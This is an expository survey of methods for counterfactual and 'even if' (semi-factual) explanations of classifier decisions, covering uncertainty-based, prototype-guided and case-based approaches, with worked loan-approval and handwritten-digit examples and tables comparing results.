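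People cannot always tell by looking whether a model is unsure because an image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. To make digits that fit two classes, the creators of the Ambiguous-MNIST dataset mixed the latent representations of two different digits and decoded the result into an image, as *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that they then compared the outputs of several networks and removed "junk" images on which the networks disagreed too much. An edit that stops halfway between two digits in latent space can also produce either an ambiguous digit or junk. Someone who sees an odd stroke in it cannot know whether the model treats the image as an unclear 4 or as something foreign.

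Displaying the probability cannot remove this difficulty, because the number is the same in both cases. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* criticizes several papers that use confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs without considering that the classes may overlap. Using separate measures for ambiguity and unfamiliarity works better. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) found that scores based on softmax probabilities were good at detecting ambiguous digits, but less good at detecting ambiguous pictures of clothing. Some other scores detected only inputs unlike the training data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, was the best at detecting clothing among digits. It rebuilt the unfamiliar pictures so badly that its errors identified them almost perfectly.

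A larger edit can move an input out of the overlap between two classes, but it may leave an unfamiliar input just as unfamiliar. If the applicant with an income of 2,000 asked for 900 instead of 1,005, her probability of approval would rise to almost 1, but the bank would know no more about people like her.

The most informative second example is the nearest real case. If several real cases are close by and have different outcomes, the classes overlap, but if even the nearest is far away, the model is extrapolating. The choice of distance measure matters because networks sometimes give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same latent representation as familiar ones. A search in latent space could then return a close match for a picture that resembles nothing in the training data.

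### When a third class gets in the way

In a two-class model, evidence against one class is evidence for the other, but with more classes, the probability that the original class loses may go to one that nobody asked about. When Vermeire and Martens covered parts of a warplane in a picture, the network's output changed to "wing". When they blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck in a picture labelled "military uniform", the output changed to "mask". Each edit is a valid counterfactual if any change of class counts, but few people would want to know why a picture showed a uniform rather than a mask.

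Suppose a classifier for three digits gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for 9, 0.06 for 7 and 0.04 for 4. A softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to that class's score, so lowering only the score for 9 leaves the ratio of 7 to 4 at 3 to 2. If the score for 9 falls by 3, the probabilities become 0.31 for 9, 0.41 for 7 and 0.28 for 4, so the output is 7 even if the designer wanted a 4. Removing all the evidence for 9 would not help, because 7 would then get 0.60 and 4 would get 0.40. Raising the score for 4 by 3.2 instead gives 0.51 for 4, 0.46 for 9 and 0.03 for 7. Real edits usually change all the scores at once, so the result tends to fall between these cases.

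Naming a target class in advance directs the search, but the search may not reach that class. Vermeire and Martens took 2,121 pictures that a network had misclassified and tried to reach the correct class by covering segments. They succeeded for 86% of the pictures within 15 seconds each. In all but one of the 290 failures, the edit narrowed the gap between the correct class and the network's output. Many of the failures came from pictures that plainly showed two things, such as a computer mouse on a desk, so neither label was really wrong. Of 57 pictures of mice that the network had labelled "desk", 36 did not reach "mouse" in the time allowed.

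When the model classifies a picture correctly, Kenny and Keane push the picture away from its current class and use the first new class it enters as the target, because a search for a fixed target can get stuck. This makes it easier to find an edit, but the user may have had a different comparison in mind.

Displaying probabilities helps here only if they cover several classes. "4: 0.36" doesn't show whether the close alternative is 9 or 7. A larger edit helps if it adds evidence for the target, but may not help if it only removes evidence for the original class. A second example with a different target can also help. When Vermeire and Martens asked for an edit that would change "military uniform" to "suit", their method removed the name tag, the medal ribbons and the buttons. When the target was "bow tie", it removed the ribbons and a button but kept the tie. Someone who sees both results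 can tell that the ribbons count towards "military uniform" in either comparison.

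## The case for edits that land well inside the other class

If an edited 9 still looks partly like a 9, one remedy is to keep editing until it looks like an ordinary 4. People who favour this approach argue that an edit should change the model's decision and also produce an input that a person recognizes as a member of the target class. In the loan example, they would show the applicant a request for about 15 rather than one for 24.9.

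Schut and colleagues say that a counterfactual should be realistic and unambiguous. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts whether a house will sell for $300,000. If the prediction is no, an explanation that turns the garage into 100 small rooms doesn't help the owner. The combination of features also has to be realistic. Plenty of houses have one bedroom, but hardly any of those have six bathrooms. A house is ambiguous if some buyers would value it above $300,000 and others below. An input can be realistic and still ambiguous, just as a request for 24.9 is ordinary but borderline.

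To make realism measurable, they ask how probable the edited input x′ is among members of the target class y′. By Bayes' rule,

p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) × p(x′).

The classifier estimates p(y′ | x′), the probability of the target class, but it doesn't output p(x′), which describes how common such inputs are in the training data. Several earlier methods estimated p(x′) with a generative model, a second network that learns what the training data look like. Schut and colleagues instead use the classifier's epistemic uncertainty, which in a good classifier should be higher for inputs unlike its training data. They use aleatoric uncertainty to measure ambiguity.

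### Measuring uncertainty with several networks

A single probability cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so both this method and a later one use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes a common calculation based on entropy, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their separate entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric. The table applies this to two made-up loan networks.

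| Probabilities of approval | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If two networks' predicted probabilities for an application average 0.50, both may be near 0.50, or one may be near 0 and the other near 1. An average of 0.99 requires both to be at least 0.98, which leaves little room for ambiguity or disagreement.

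Schut and colleagues use this fact to simplify their method. They start with a loss that includes a penalty for total uncertainty, then prove that the penalty is unnecessary. The remaining objective is to find the x′ that minimizes

−log p̄(y′ | x′),

where p̄ is the ensemble's average probability. This loss is zero when the target class has a probability of 1, and total uncertainty is then zero too.

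The proof applies only to that ideal end point, and uncertainty has to rise before it falls on the way there. In the loan model, entropy is 0.84 bits at the original request, where the probability of approval is 0.27. It reaches 1 bit at the boundary and falls to 0.53 bits at a request for 15. A search that stops just past the boundary therefore ends near maximum uncertainty, so the benefit depends on how far the search continues.

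Schut and colleagues keep editing until the average probability of the target class across their networks exceeds 0.99. With the 50 networks they used for handwritten digits, this is a strict requirement. If one network gave the target class less than 0.5, the average would be below (49 + 0.5)/50 = 0.99, even if the other 49 gave it a probability of 1.

### One pixel at a time

The search adapts the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a method for creating adversarial examples. At each step it calculates how strongly each pixel affects the loss, picks the most influential one and changes its brightness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. No pixel may change more than five times, so a picture with 784 pixels allows at most 3,920 steps. Choosing one pixel at a time tends to keep the number of changed pixels low but does not guarantee the minimum.

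Schut and colleagues scored realism with a measure called IM1, which uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and one only on the original class. IM1 is the target-class autoencoder's error on the edited input divided by the original-class autoencoder's error. Lower values are better, and a value below 1 means the edited input fits the target class better than the original class. The table shows averages for 100 inputs from each dataset, with the size of the edit (the Manhattan distance between the original and edited inputs) after the slash. The prototype-guided method is an older method that also aims for realistic edits.

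| Data | JSMA | Prototype-guided search | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.11 / 14.4 | 1.12 / 47.7 | 0.98 / 38.3 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 1.06 / 1.23 | 2.81 / 1.27 | 0.89 / 2.57 |
| Boston house prices | 1.50 / 0.72 | 2.55 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 1.47 |

The new method had the best IM1 score on all three datasets, but its edits were two to three times as large as JSMA's. Larger edits do not always score better. On the digits, prototype-guided search made the largest edits and scored no better than JSMA.

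The comparison with prototype-guided search is inconclusive. That method's published score on the breast cancer data was about as good as Schut and colleagues' own, but they could not reproduce it. They also did not ask people to judge the images, because human evaluation is hard to do at scale. They do show examples, and note that the strokes are rougher than real handwriting because their method changes single pixels.

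The method also needs a classifier with reliable uncertainty estimates. On the breast cancer data, a single ordinary network was no less confident on random numbers than on real patient data. An ensemble of 50 networks could distinguish the two after adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data. On the digit data, edits became more realistic as the ensemble grew to about ten networks, then stopped improving.

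### A different objective after 0.5

Sokol and colleagues extend the idea to most of the qualities researchers want from a counterfactual. They express plausibility as low epistemic uncertainty at the edited input, and a clear class as low aleatoric uncertainty. For robustness, they require low total uncertainty throughout a small region around the edited input, which also protects an applicant who doesn't follow the advice exactly. Closeness to the original input is an exception, because the uncertainty at an edited input does not depend on where the edit began.

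Until the target class reaches a probability of 0.5, their search raises that probability and avoids regions of high epistemic uncertainty. After that, it also tries to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Waiting makes sense because an edit to a refused application has to pass through the region where the model is undecided. A strong penalty on aleatoric uncertainty from the start could push the application back towards a confident refusal.

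The user chooses the target probability at which the search ends, so someone who chose 0.5 would never reach the second stage. Past 0.5, one version adds a penalty for distance from the original. The other uses uncertainty alone and rewards keeping at least one highly ambiguous point nearby, as a rough substitute for staying close to the original.

Sokol and colleagues compared both versions with four existing methods on nine tabular datasets. The version without a distance penalty gave the target class higher probabilities, but it did poorly on closeness to the original, number of features changed and consistency of explanations for similar people. Its edits were also further from real data, although it was designed to produce plausible ones. Adding the distance penalty lowered confidence somewhat but markedly improved closeness, plausibility and consistency, so using uncertainty and distance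 together worked better on most measures than using uncertainty alone.

The results on ambiguity are harder to interpret. Edits chosen only for low epistemic uncertainty had slightly clearer classes than edits that also took aleatoric uncertainty into account, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be due to the measure, which uses the original and the edited input as the only examples of their classes and tests how well they classify real cases nearby. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that edits close to the boundary can score well on it even though they are ambiguous by definition.

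They also warn that estimates of uncertainty depend on the type of model. An ensemble does not correct the loan model's misplaced confidence about an applicant with an income of 2,000 who asks for 500. If all the models in the ensemble were linear, they would probably all approve her, but their agreement would come from their shared linear form rather than from training data on similar applicants.

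### Replacing what is unusual

Kenny and Keane decide how far to edit by looking at what is normal in the target class. Their method, PIECE (PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations), is based on a finding from psychology that people tend to imagine unusual events replaced by normal ones. When people hear that a man died in a car crash on an unusual route home, they typically say he might have lived if he had taken his normal route.

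PIECE works with the features in the last layer before the classifier's output, each of which is either zero (inactive) or positive. Suppose the picture shows a 9 and the target class is 4. The method has three steps.

1. It collects the training pictures that the network classifies as 4, whether or not they really are 4s. For each feature, it estimates how often the feature is active in these pictures and which values it then takes. A feature of the 9 is exceptional if its value would have a probability below 0.05 among the 4s.
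2. It replaces exceptional values with the values expected for a 4, starting with the least probable. It does this only where the replacement raises the score for 4.
3. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to find a picture whose features match the altered list.

The next table shows the second step for four made-up features.

| Value in the 9 | Values among the 4s | Effect of a higher value on the score for 4 | Result |
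|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | active in 98%, with an average of 3 | raises it | changed to 3 |
| 0 | active in 80%, with an average of 2 | raises it | unchanged, because 20% of 4s also lack it |
| 6 | as high as this in 1%, with an average of 2 | lowers it | changed to 2 |
| 6 | as high as this in 1%, with an average of 2 | raises it | unchanged, because lowering it would count against 4 |

PIECE makes a counterfactual by changing every exceptional feature, so it has no confidence threshold. The result usually lies well inside the target class because no remaining feature is both very unusual for that class and unfavourable to it. But the image may not reach the target class at all. If the target is the digit 4, for example, a change that raises the score for 4 may raise the score for 7 even more. The GAN may also be unable to generate an image that matches the altered features.

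### The comparison with Min-Edit

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on the 163 digits described earlier and on 60 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared it with Min-Edit and three other methods on the digits, but only two of these worked on the photographs. The probabilities below are averages from Monte Carlo dropout.

| Method | Mean probability, digits | Mean probability, photographs | Distance from nearest training digit | Substitutability, digits |
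|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 43% |
| Min-Edit with a distance penalty | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 40% |
| Prototype-guided search | 0.53 | not tested | 1.02 | 35% |
| Contrastive Explanations Method | 0.62 | not tested | 0.99 | 44% |
| PIECE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 69% |

Substitutability measures how well the edited digits can replace real ones as training data. Kenny and Keane used them to train a simple classifier, which labels a new digit by finding the most similar examples, and expressed its accuracy as a share of the roughly 97% it reaches with the full training set. PIECE's score of 69% means that the classifier got about 67% of real digits right after learning from 163 edited ones. With Min-Edit's digits, it got about 42% right.

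The difference between 0.99 and 0.52 is weaker evidence for PIECE than it looks, because Min-Edit's low confidence is partly a result of how Kenny and Keane set it to stop as soon as the decision changed. The choice of pictures may also have lowered its confidence. The network had misclassified 41 of the 163 digits and had given its answer a probability below 0.8 for another 62, so many of the digits probably started close to a boundary and needed only a small edit to cross it.

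Substitutability and distance from the training data are better evidence, since neither measures confidence directly. But an edit that stops halfway between a 9 and a 4 is likely to score poorly on both measures. A fairer test would let Min-Edit continue until it also reached 0.99 confidence before comparing the pictures. This would show whether PIECE's advantage comes from replacing unusual features or just from going further. Without that test, the experiment mainly shows that edits well inside a class resemble that class more than edits at its border do.

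Across the methods, edited digits closer to the training data also tended to get higher and more stable probabilities, with correlations of about 0.8. This supports the idea that confidence and plausibility increase together. But PIECE alone may account for some of that correlation, because its results were far from those of the other methods on both measures.

### Aiming at a typical member of the class

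In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise proposed a more direct way to make an edit resemble the target class. An autoencoder turns the training pictures into latent representations, and the average for each class is its prototype. The search then minimizes a sum of terms that penalize a wrong prediction, a large edit, a picture that the autoencoder cannot rebuild well, and a large distance from the target class's prototype.

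The weight on the last term strongly affects where the edit lands. Suppose the average approved applicant has an income of 60 and a loan of 15, and consider only the squared distances from the original application and from this prototype. If the prototype has a weight of 0.25, the weighted sum is smallest at an income of 44 and a loan of 27, which is exactly on the boundary. A weight of 1 gives an income of 50 and a loan of 22.5, with an approval probability of 0.82, and a weight of 4 raises the probability to 0.95.

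A prototype therefore guides an edit toward the class but doesn't ensure that the edit ends deep inside it. In Kenny and Keane's experiment, prototype-guided search produced digits with an average probability of only 0.53. Schut and colleagues also object that users have to choose a weight for every term.

### When the bank retrains its model

For a loan applicant, the most important argument for larger edits is that they are more likely to still work after the model changes. After the slight retraining, for example, the bank refused 24.9 but still approved 15.

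Retraining can produce a different model even without new data, because training often involves random choices. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the lowest-cost counterfactuals often lie close to the boundary, which makes them particularly unstable under such retraining.

The loan model shows how much a larger edit can help. Suppose retraining shifts the constant in the formula by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

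| Loan | Cut from the original request | Probability of approval now | Chance that the retrained model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 | 5.1 | 0.505 | 52% |
| 22.5 | 7.5 | 0.62 | 84% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 15 | 15 | 0.88 | over 99.9% |

The applicant who asks for 24.9 has only slightly better than an even chance of approval. Cutting the request to 20 removes most of the risk of rejection, but cutting it further to 15 raises the chance of approval by only about two percentage points. On these assumptions, robustness is a good reason to leave some margin but a weak one for going as far as the middle of the class.

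A higher probability does not protect equally against every change. Suppose one edit gives an applicant an income of 40 and a loan of 20, and another gives an income of 60 and a loan of 30. Both have an approval probability of 0.73. If retraining changes the weight on the loan from −0.2 to −0.24, the probability falls to 0.55 for the smaller loan, which the bank still approves, and to 0.45 for the larger loan, which it refuses.

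Training several models in advance and requiring them to agree can guard against a wider range of changes. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) does this by setting an adjustable minimum for the ensemble's average probability of the target class. Raising the minimum moves the edit further from the boundary, which makes it more robust but also further from the original input. The minimum is very similar to the 0.99 threshold that Schut and colleagues use, although they introduced theirs to make explanations easier to interpret.

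How much protection such methods offer depends on which changes a test includes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares results across four tabular datasets, five networks per dataset and eight kinds of model change. It finds that published robustness scores cannot be compared with one another, and that a guarantee against limited changes to a model's parameters is little help in predicting what happens after retraining.

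It also warns against reading a robustness score without the distance of the edits and the share of people for whom the method finds one. For example, a method that finds edits for only 30 of 100 applicants gets a perfect score if all 30 edits survive retraining. A method that finds edits for all 100 and keeps 80 of them valid would score lower but help 50 more people.

### Changes that the decision did not need

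An edit that goes well beyond the boundary loses the main advantage of the smallest edit, which is that every change in it is necessary. If repainting the kitchen is enough to change the prediction for a house, Schut and colleagues themselves prefer that to repainting both the kitchen and the bathroom. But if repainting the kitchen raises the probability of the new class to only 0.55, a search with a threshold of 0.99 will continue, and may well repaint the bathroom too.

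This is a serious problem for someone who has to make the changes. It matters less for a picture, where nobody has to carry out the edit and a typical 4 may be easier to understand than a half-open 9. A bank could also report both edits, so the applicant knows that 24.9 is the current limit and 20 is a safer request.

Methods that use a generator may also make changes that have no effect on the classifier's output. The last step of PIECE searches for a picture whose features match the altered list, without separately requiring the pixels to stay close to the original. Two pictures with identical features in that layer get identical probabilities, so the GAN can change anything that does not affect those features. If stroke thickness does not affect them, for example, the GAN may draw the edited digit with thicker strokes, and a viewer could easily mistake the thickness for part of the explanation.

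Generators can also leave out features that the classifier uses. Suppose a network responds strongly to a few isolated specks. A pixel-by-pixel search might find them, but a generator trained only on clean handwriting may be unable to draw them and may show an open loop instead. Its picture may correctly show that opening the loop also changes the decision, but the viewer would not learn about the network's sensitivity to specks. This explanation may satisfy someone who wants to know how the model treats ordinary digits, but not someone looking for faults.

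Schut and colleagues avoid a generator partly because explanations inherit its flaws, such as the blurry pictures some generators produce. Their method changes only pixels that affect the classifier's output, at least when it chooses them. This helps make the explanations faithful to the classifier, but it may also cause the rough strokes.

### Confidence without visible evidence

Without a generator, a search can raise the probability of the target class and still produce an unrecognizable picture. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, compared two ways of editing digits until the target class reached a probability of 0.9. Optimizing only for that probability produced pictures that looked like adversarial examples. The pictures looked more like the target digits when the search also made the network's raw scores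 resemble those of real members of the class.

A softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. In a three-class classifier, scores of 6, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.987, and so do scores of 12, 7 and 7. If real members of that class usually have scores near 6, 1 and 1, the second set is a sign that something is odd, but the probability is the same. Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 failed edits that a network had classified as 0. The scores for the other nine digits were generally higher than for real 0s.

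The same thing happened with film reviews. To make a positive review negative, the search that only raised the probability of the negative class replaced "best" with "Feroz", an actor's name, while the search that also matched the scores replaced it with "mediocre". But even this second search could leave strong evidence for the original class, as in "This film is terrible and great", which the network classified as negative.

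Schut and colleagues' ensemble makes this kind of misleading confidence less likely, because many networks must confidently assign the edited input to the other class, but the networks could still all make the same mistake.

### Five methods and every target class

Most tests of these methods allow only one target class for each picture, often one that is easy to reach. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), instead tried to turn each picture into every other class. They ran five methods on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with nine network designs in total. The table shows how often each method reached its target class within the time limit, and for how many pictures it reached at least one.

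| Method | Digits: all targets | Digits: at least one target | Photographs: all targets | Photographs: at least one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Min-Edit with a distance penalty | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Pixel search without a generator | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Prototype-guided search | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |

PIECE did worst on the digits by a wide margin. Kenny and Keane had reported that it never failed to find a counterfactual, but in their tests PIECE selected the target class itself whenever the network's classification was correct. Edits between similar digits generally succeeded more often. PIECE turned 57% of 4s into 9s but only 9% of 7s into 6s. It turned only 33% of 9s into 4s, which is the standard illustration in this field.

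Some of these failures were attempts that ran out of time. When Kareem and colleagues left those out, PIECE's success rate for turning a 9 into a 4 rose to 46%. They also suspect that unsuitable settings and faults in the original code contributed to the failures. The figures therefore do not show that the target classes were impossible to reach. Still, a method that aims for the middle of a class has a practical disadvantage if it often fails to reach that class.

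PIECE also lost most of its advantage in plausibility. Among successful edits, its digits and Min-Edit's scored almost the same on three measures of plausibility, and the edits were about the same size. But the averages come from different sets of pictures, which weakens this evidence. PIECE succeeded less often, and probably on easier pairs of classes. Kareem and colleagues also did not repeat the measurement on which PIECE had done so well, the one made with random parts of the network switched off.

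The choice of measure can decide which method appears most plausible. Prototype-guided search had the best average IM1 score on both datasets but the worst Moran's I, which is close to 1 when neighbouring pixels have similar brightness and close to 0 when brightness is random. This was partly because some of its pictures contained checkerboard patterns. Kenny and Keane, however, had found that prototype-guided search came last on IM1 for digits. Across almost 23,000 edited digits, the correlation between IM1 and a measure of similarity to real members of the target class was only 0.014.

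These results weaken the computational case for edits well inside a class. Requiring edits to be realistic is reasonable, but researchers' measures of realism barely agree, so a good score on one cannot show that a person would find the picture convincing.

Faithfulness is even harder to measure. Kareem and colleagues point out that there is usually no ground truth, because nobody knows independently what a network's decision depends on. Synthetic datasets could solve this, because researchers can choose in advance which features determine the class. For a real picture, a simpler check is to undo one visible change at a time and run the classifier again. If undoing the thickening of a stroke doesn't change the probabilities, the thickening was probably not part of the reason for the classifier's decision.

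*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead tries to train the model itself to learn plausible explanations. If this works, an edit could look realistic without a generator to improve it, which would reduce the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. It would not help an applicant the bank has already refused, however, because an explanation of the retrained model would not explain the old model's decision.

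## The case for "even if" explanations

Anyone who wants an edit to change the decision must choose how far past the boundary it should go. A semi-factual explanation keeps the original decision, and its supporters think a change that makes no difference can be as informative as one that does. In their survey, Aryal and Keane describe a trainee doctor who learns that a tumour half the size would still need surgery, and a farmer who learns that, because of the soil, doubling the fertiliser would not raise the yield.

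### How "even if" changes judgements of cause

Much of the psychological evidence comes from McCloy and Byrne's (2002) *Semifactual "Even If" Thinking*. According to the survey, participants read matched scenarios, such as one in which Philip eats an ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. The counterfactual is that he would have been fine if only he had not chosen the sundae. The semi-factual is that he would have had the reaction even if he had chosen the banana split, because both desserts contain ice cream.

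Counterfactuals strengthened people's judgment that the choice of dessert caused the reaction, while semi-factuals weakened it. Aryal and Keane (2026) note that "even if" thoughts also reduced regret. In another experiment, counterfactuals made people think of desserts that would have prevented the reaction, such as cheesecake, while semi-factuals made them think of ones that would not have, such as baked Alaska.

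Both statements about Philip are true and describe the same allergy. They differ only in the alternative that people compare with the sundae. A bank could use this effect to correct an applicant who overestimates the importance of the loan's size, but it could just as easily mislead an applicant who was right about it. The scenarios were also about everyday events, and Aryal and Keane caution that nobody will know how people respond to semi-factuals about AI systems until researchers run carefully controlled studies.

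Linguists have studied how "even" suggests an extreme case. "Even Neville passed the exam" suggests that Neville is one of the weaker students, so it is no surprise that the others passed. "Even if you had asked for 26, the bank would have refused" similarly suggests that it would have refused 27, 28 and 29. That inference is correct in the loan model, where every increase in the loan lowers the score. It could be wrong for a bank with a special scheme for loans between 27 and 28, because that bank might refuse 26 and 30 but approve 27.5.

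### Past cases that make a stronger argument

Researchers used semi-factuals to explain automated decisions long before they adopted the name. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by comparing it with old ones, and can explain its decision by showing a similar past case with the same outcome. But the most similar case is not always the most convincing. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, imagine a bank that refuses Mary a loan. The bank could point to Belinda, an almost identical customer whom it also refused. Sally is a better example, because she had a much higher credit score than Mary and still did not get the loan. This is an a fortiori argument, since if Sally's score was not enough, Mary's lower score certainly isn't.

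In 2004, Doyle and colleagues proposed the earliest method of this kind that the survey found. Their program supported a decision to send home a patient with a moderate temperature by looking for a past patient who went home with a higher one. It found similar cases, then ranked them with hand-written scores for how convincing each difference would be. In a medical test, its cases made better explanations than the three nearest neighbours. But writing the scores took a lot of expert work, and the researchers had to revise them halfway through one study to match users' opinions.

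Doyle and colleagues argued that cases near the decision boundary are often less convincing because they are more likely to be unusual for their class. Nugent and colleagues (2009) preferred those cases. They fitted a simple model to the cases around the one they wanted to explain, then chose the neighbour whose predicted probability was closest to the decision boundary. Users were more satisfied with these examples than with ordinary nearest neighbours, and had more confidence in them. Both groups compared their examples only with ordinary neighbours, so their results don't show whether borderline cases are better.

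Cummins and Bridge (2006) avoid hand-written scores with a method called KLEOR (Knowledge-Light Explanation-Oriented Retrieval). It first finds the nearest past case with the opposite outcome, then looks for the case closest to that one among those with the same outcome as the case being explained. The table applies the method to the applicant with an income of 40 who asked for 30, using three made-up past cases and straight-line distances.

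| Past case | Income | Loan | Decision | Distance from the applicant | Distance from the approved case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest approved case | 41 | 25 | approval | 5.1 | 0 |
| Ann | 38 | 24.5 | refusal | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 40 | 28 | refusal | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The simplest version of KLEOR picks Ann, who is slightly closer to the approved case. But Ann earned less than the applicant, so her refusal is a weak argument for refusing the applicant. A stricter version accepts only cases that are closer to the applicant than the approved case is. That rules out Ann and leaves Ben, who had the same income, asked for less and was still refused. A third version compares features separately and favours cases that lie between the applicant and the approved case on as many of them as possible, so it also picks Ben. In Cummins and Bridge's own test, people rated examples from the first and third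 versions as highly as examples chosen using hand-written scores.

### What counts as a good semi-factual

Aryal and Keane turn these ideas into a list of requirements in their survey. An edit should keep the decision the same, change few features and produce a plausible input. People should find it convincing even if it surprises them, and accepting it should change their beliefs about what caused the decision. It should also not mislead them, for example by changing a feature that is only a proxy for another, or by relying on an interaction with features it does not mention. Aryal and Keane are unsure whether any current method meets all the requirements.

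Some of the requirements conflict. A surprising edit is usually a large one, so the standard "best" semi-factual is designed to go right up to the boundary, as the loan example showed. It stops short only if the key feature runs out of plausible values first. An image edited this way contains as much evidence for the other class as possible without changing the output, so its mixed features are intentional. Edits that change only features the model ignores are an exception, because they move parallel to the boundary. Some researchers call these alterfactuals.

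Robustness is another of the survey's criteria, and a borderline edit lacks it. If the bank retrains its model and the constant rises from 1 to 1.1, the boundary for an income of 40 moves to 25.5. The bank would then approve a request for 25.1, so "even if you had asked for 25.1" would no longer be true. The bank would still refuse a request for 27, so a semi-factual that used 27 would be more robust but less surprising.

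### Stopping just before the digit changes

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE, their method of replacing features that are unusual in the target class, on semi-factuals as well as counterfactuals. They used 60 handwritten digits, six of each, all correctly classified by the network. PIECE replaced one feature at a time and stopped when the next replacement would have changed the network's decision. For comparison, they stopped the two Min-Edit methods one step before the decision changed. They then added up the differences in brightness between the original and edited pictures, and counted a larger total as better.

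PIECE made significantly larger changes than either of the other methods. Kenny and Keane also stopped PIECE after a quarter, half or three quarters of its replacements, and let the other methods move the same distance in latent space. PIECE still changed the pixels more at every stage.

But pixel distance is a crude measure of an explanation's quality. Moving a 9 two pixels to the right changes many pixels without making it look more like a 4, and closing a small gap in the loop may matter much more to a reader even though it changes few pixels. The result shows that PIECE can change a picture a lot before the network's output changes, but it doesn't show that people understand the picture better.

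As PIECE made more replacements, the average and spread of the network's probabilities under Monte Carlo dropout changed significantly, and so did the distance from the nearest training digit. IM1 did not change significantly. Kenny and Keane conclude that semi-factuals may become less plausible as they improve on the distance measure. The probabilities should change near the boundary even if the pictures still look like real handwriting, so the distance from the training data is stronger evidence of lost plausibility.

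Stopping early also gives up most of PIECE's main advantage, the high confidence that its counterfactuals reach by continuing into the target class.

Kenny and Keane also argue that semi-factuals are easier to interpret because they need fewer changes than edits that cross the boundary. This holds for edits that stop well short of the boundary, but the difference almost disappears when designers look for the largest change that doesn't cross it. Reducing a request from 30 to 25.1, just short of the boundary, takes a cut of 4.9, and reducing it to 24.9, just past the boundary, takes a cut of 5.1.

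### Most distant neighbours

An alternative to editing is to choose a real case. Aryal and Keane's survey introduced a simple method called Most Distant Neighbours, which looks for a past case with the same outcome that is very different on one key feature and similar on the rest. It scores each case as

(matching features ÷ all features) + (difference on the key feature ÷ largest available difference).

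Two values of a continuous feature count as matching if they differ by less than 20% of a standard deviation. The method treats each feature in turn as the key feature and keeps the case with the highest score overall.

A high value on one part of the score can make up for a low value on the other. Suppose there are four features and the largest available difference in the loan is 20. A case that matches the applicant on three features and differs by 5 on the loan scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A case that matches on no features and differs by 20 on the loan also scores 0 + 1 = 1. Only the first is a reasonable "even if" example, because the second is too unlike the applicant.

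The survey compared Most Distant Neighbours with Nugent and colleagues' method and the three versions of KLEOR on seven tabular datasets. Most Distant Neighbours came first on three of the six measures, but all three rewarded distance from the original. One of them was the method's own scoring formula, so that result means little. It ranked fourth for closeness to the rest of the class, probably because it selects outliers. On three datasets, all of its cases fell into the group with the most changed features. Nugent and colleagues' method was more balanced.

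The 2024 paper partly corrects the problem by dividing the score by the number of features that don't match. In the example above, the first case keeps its score of 1 and the second drops to 0.25. But the formula still doesn't account for direction, so it may favour a refused applicant who asked for far more, which doesn't help the reader.

### Counterfactuals as guides

KLEOR and PIECE both use the opposite class to find a semi-factual, while Most Distant Neighbours looks only at cases with the original outcome. In 2024, Aryal and Keane compared four methods of each kind on seven datasets, using five measures. The rankings alternated between the two kinds, so using a counterfactual as a guide did not determine how well a method performed. Most Distant Neighbours had the best average rank, but no method did well on everything.

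| Method | Uses a counterfactual | Distance from the original | Plausibility | Confusability | Stability | Few changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Distant Neighbours | no | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 5th | 4th |
| Class-to-class autoencoder | yes | 2nd | 5th | 7th | 1st | 8th |
| Nugent and colleagues' method | no | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 5th | 7th |

The class-to-class autoencoder is a neural network that learns typical differences between two classes and uses them to move an input partway towards the other class. Stability measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations. KLEOR had the lowest stability score on six of the seven datasets, so two nearly identical applicants might see very different examples.

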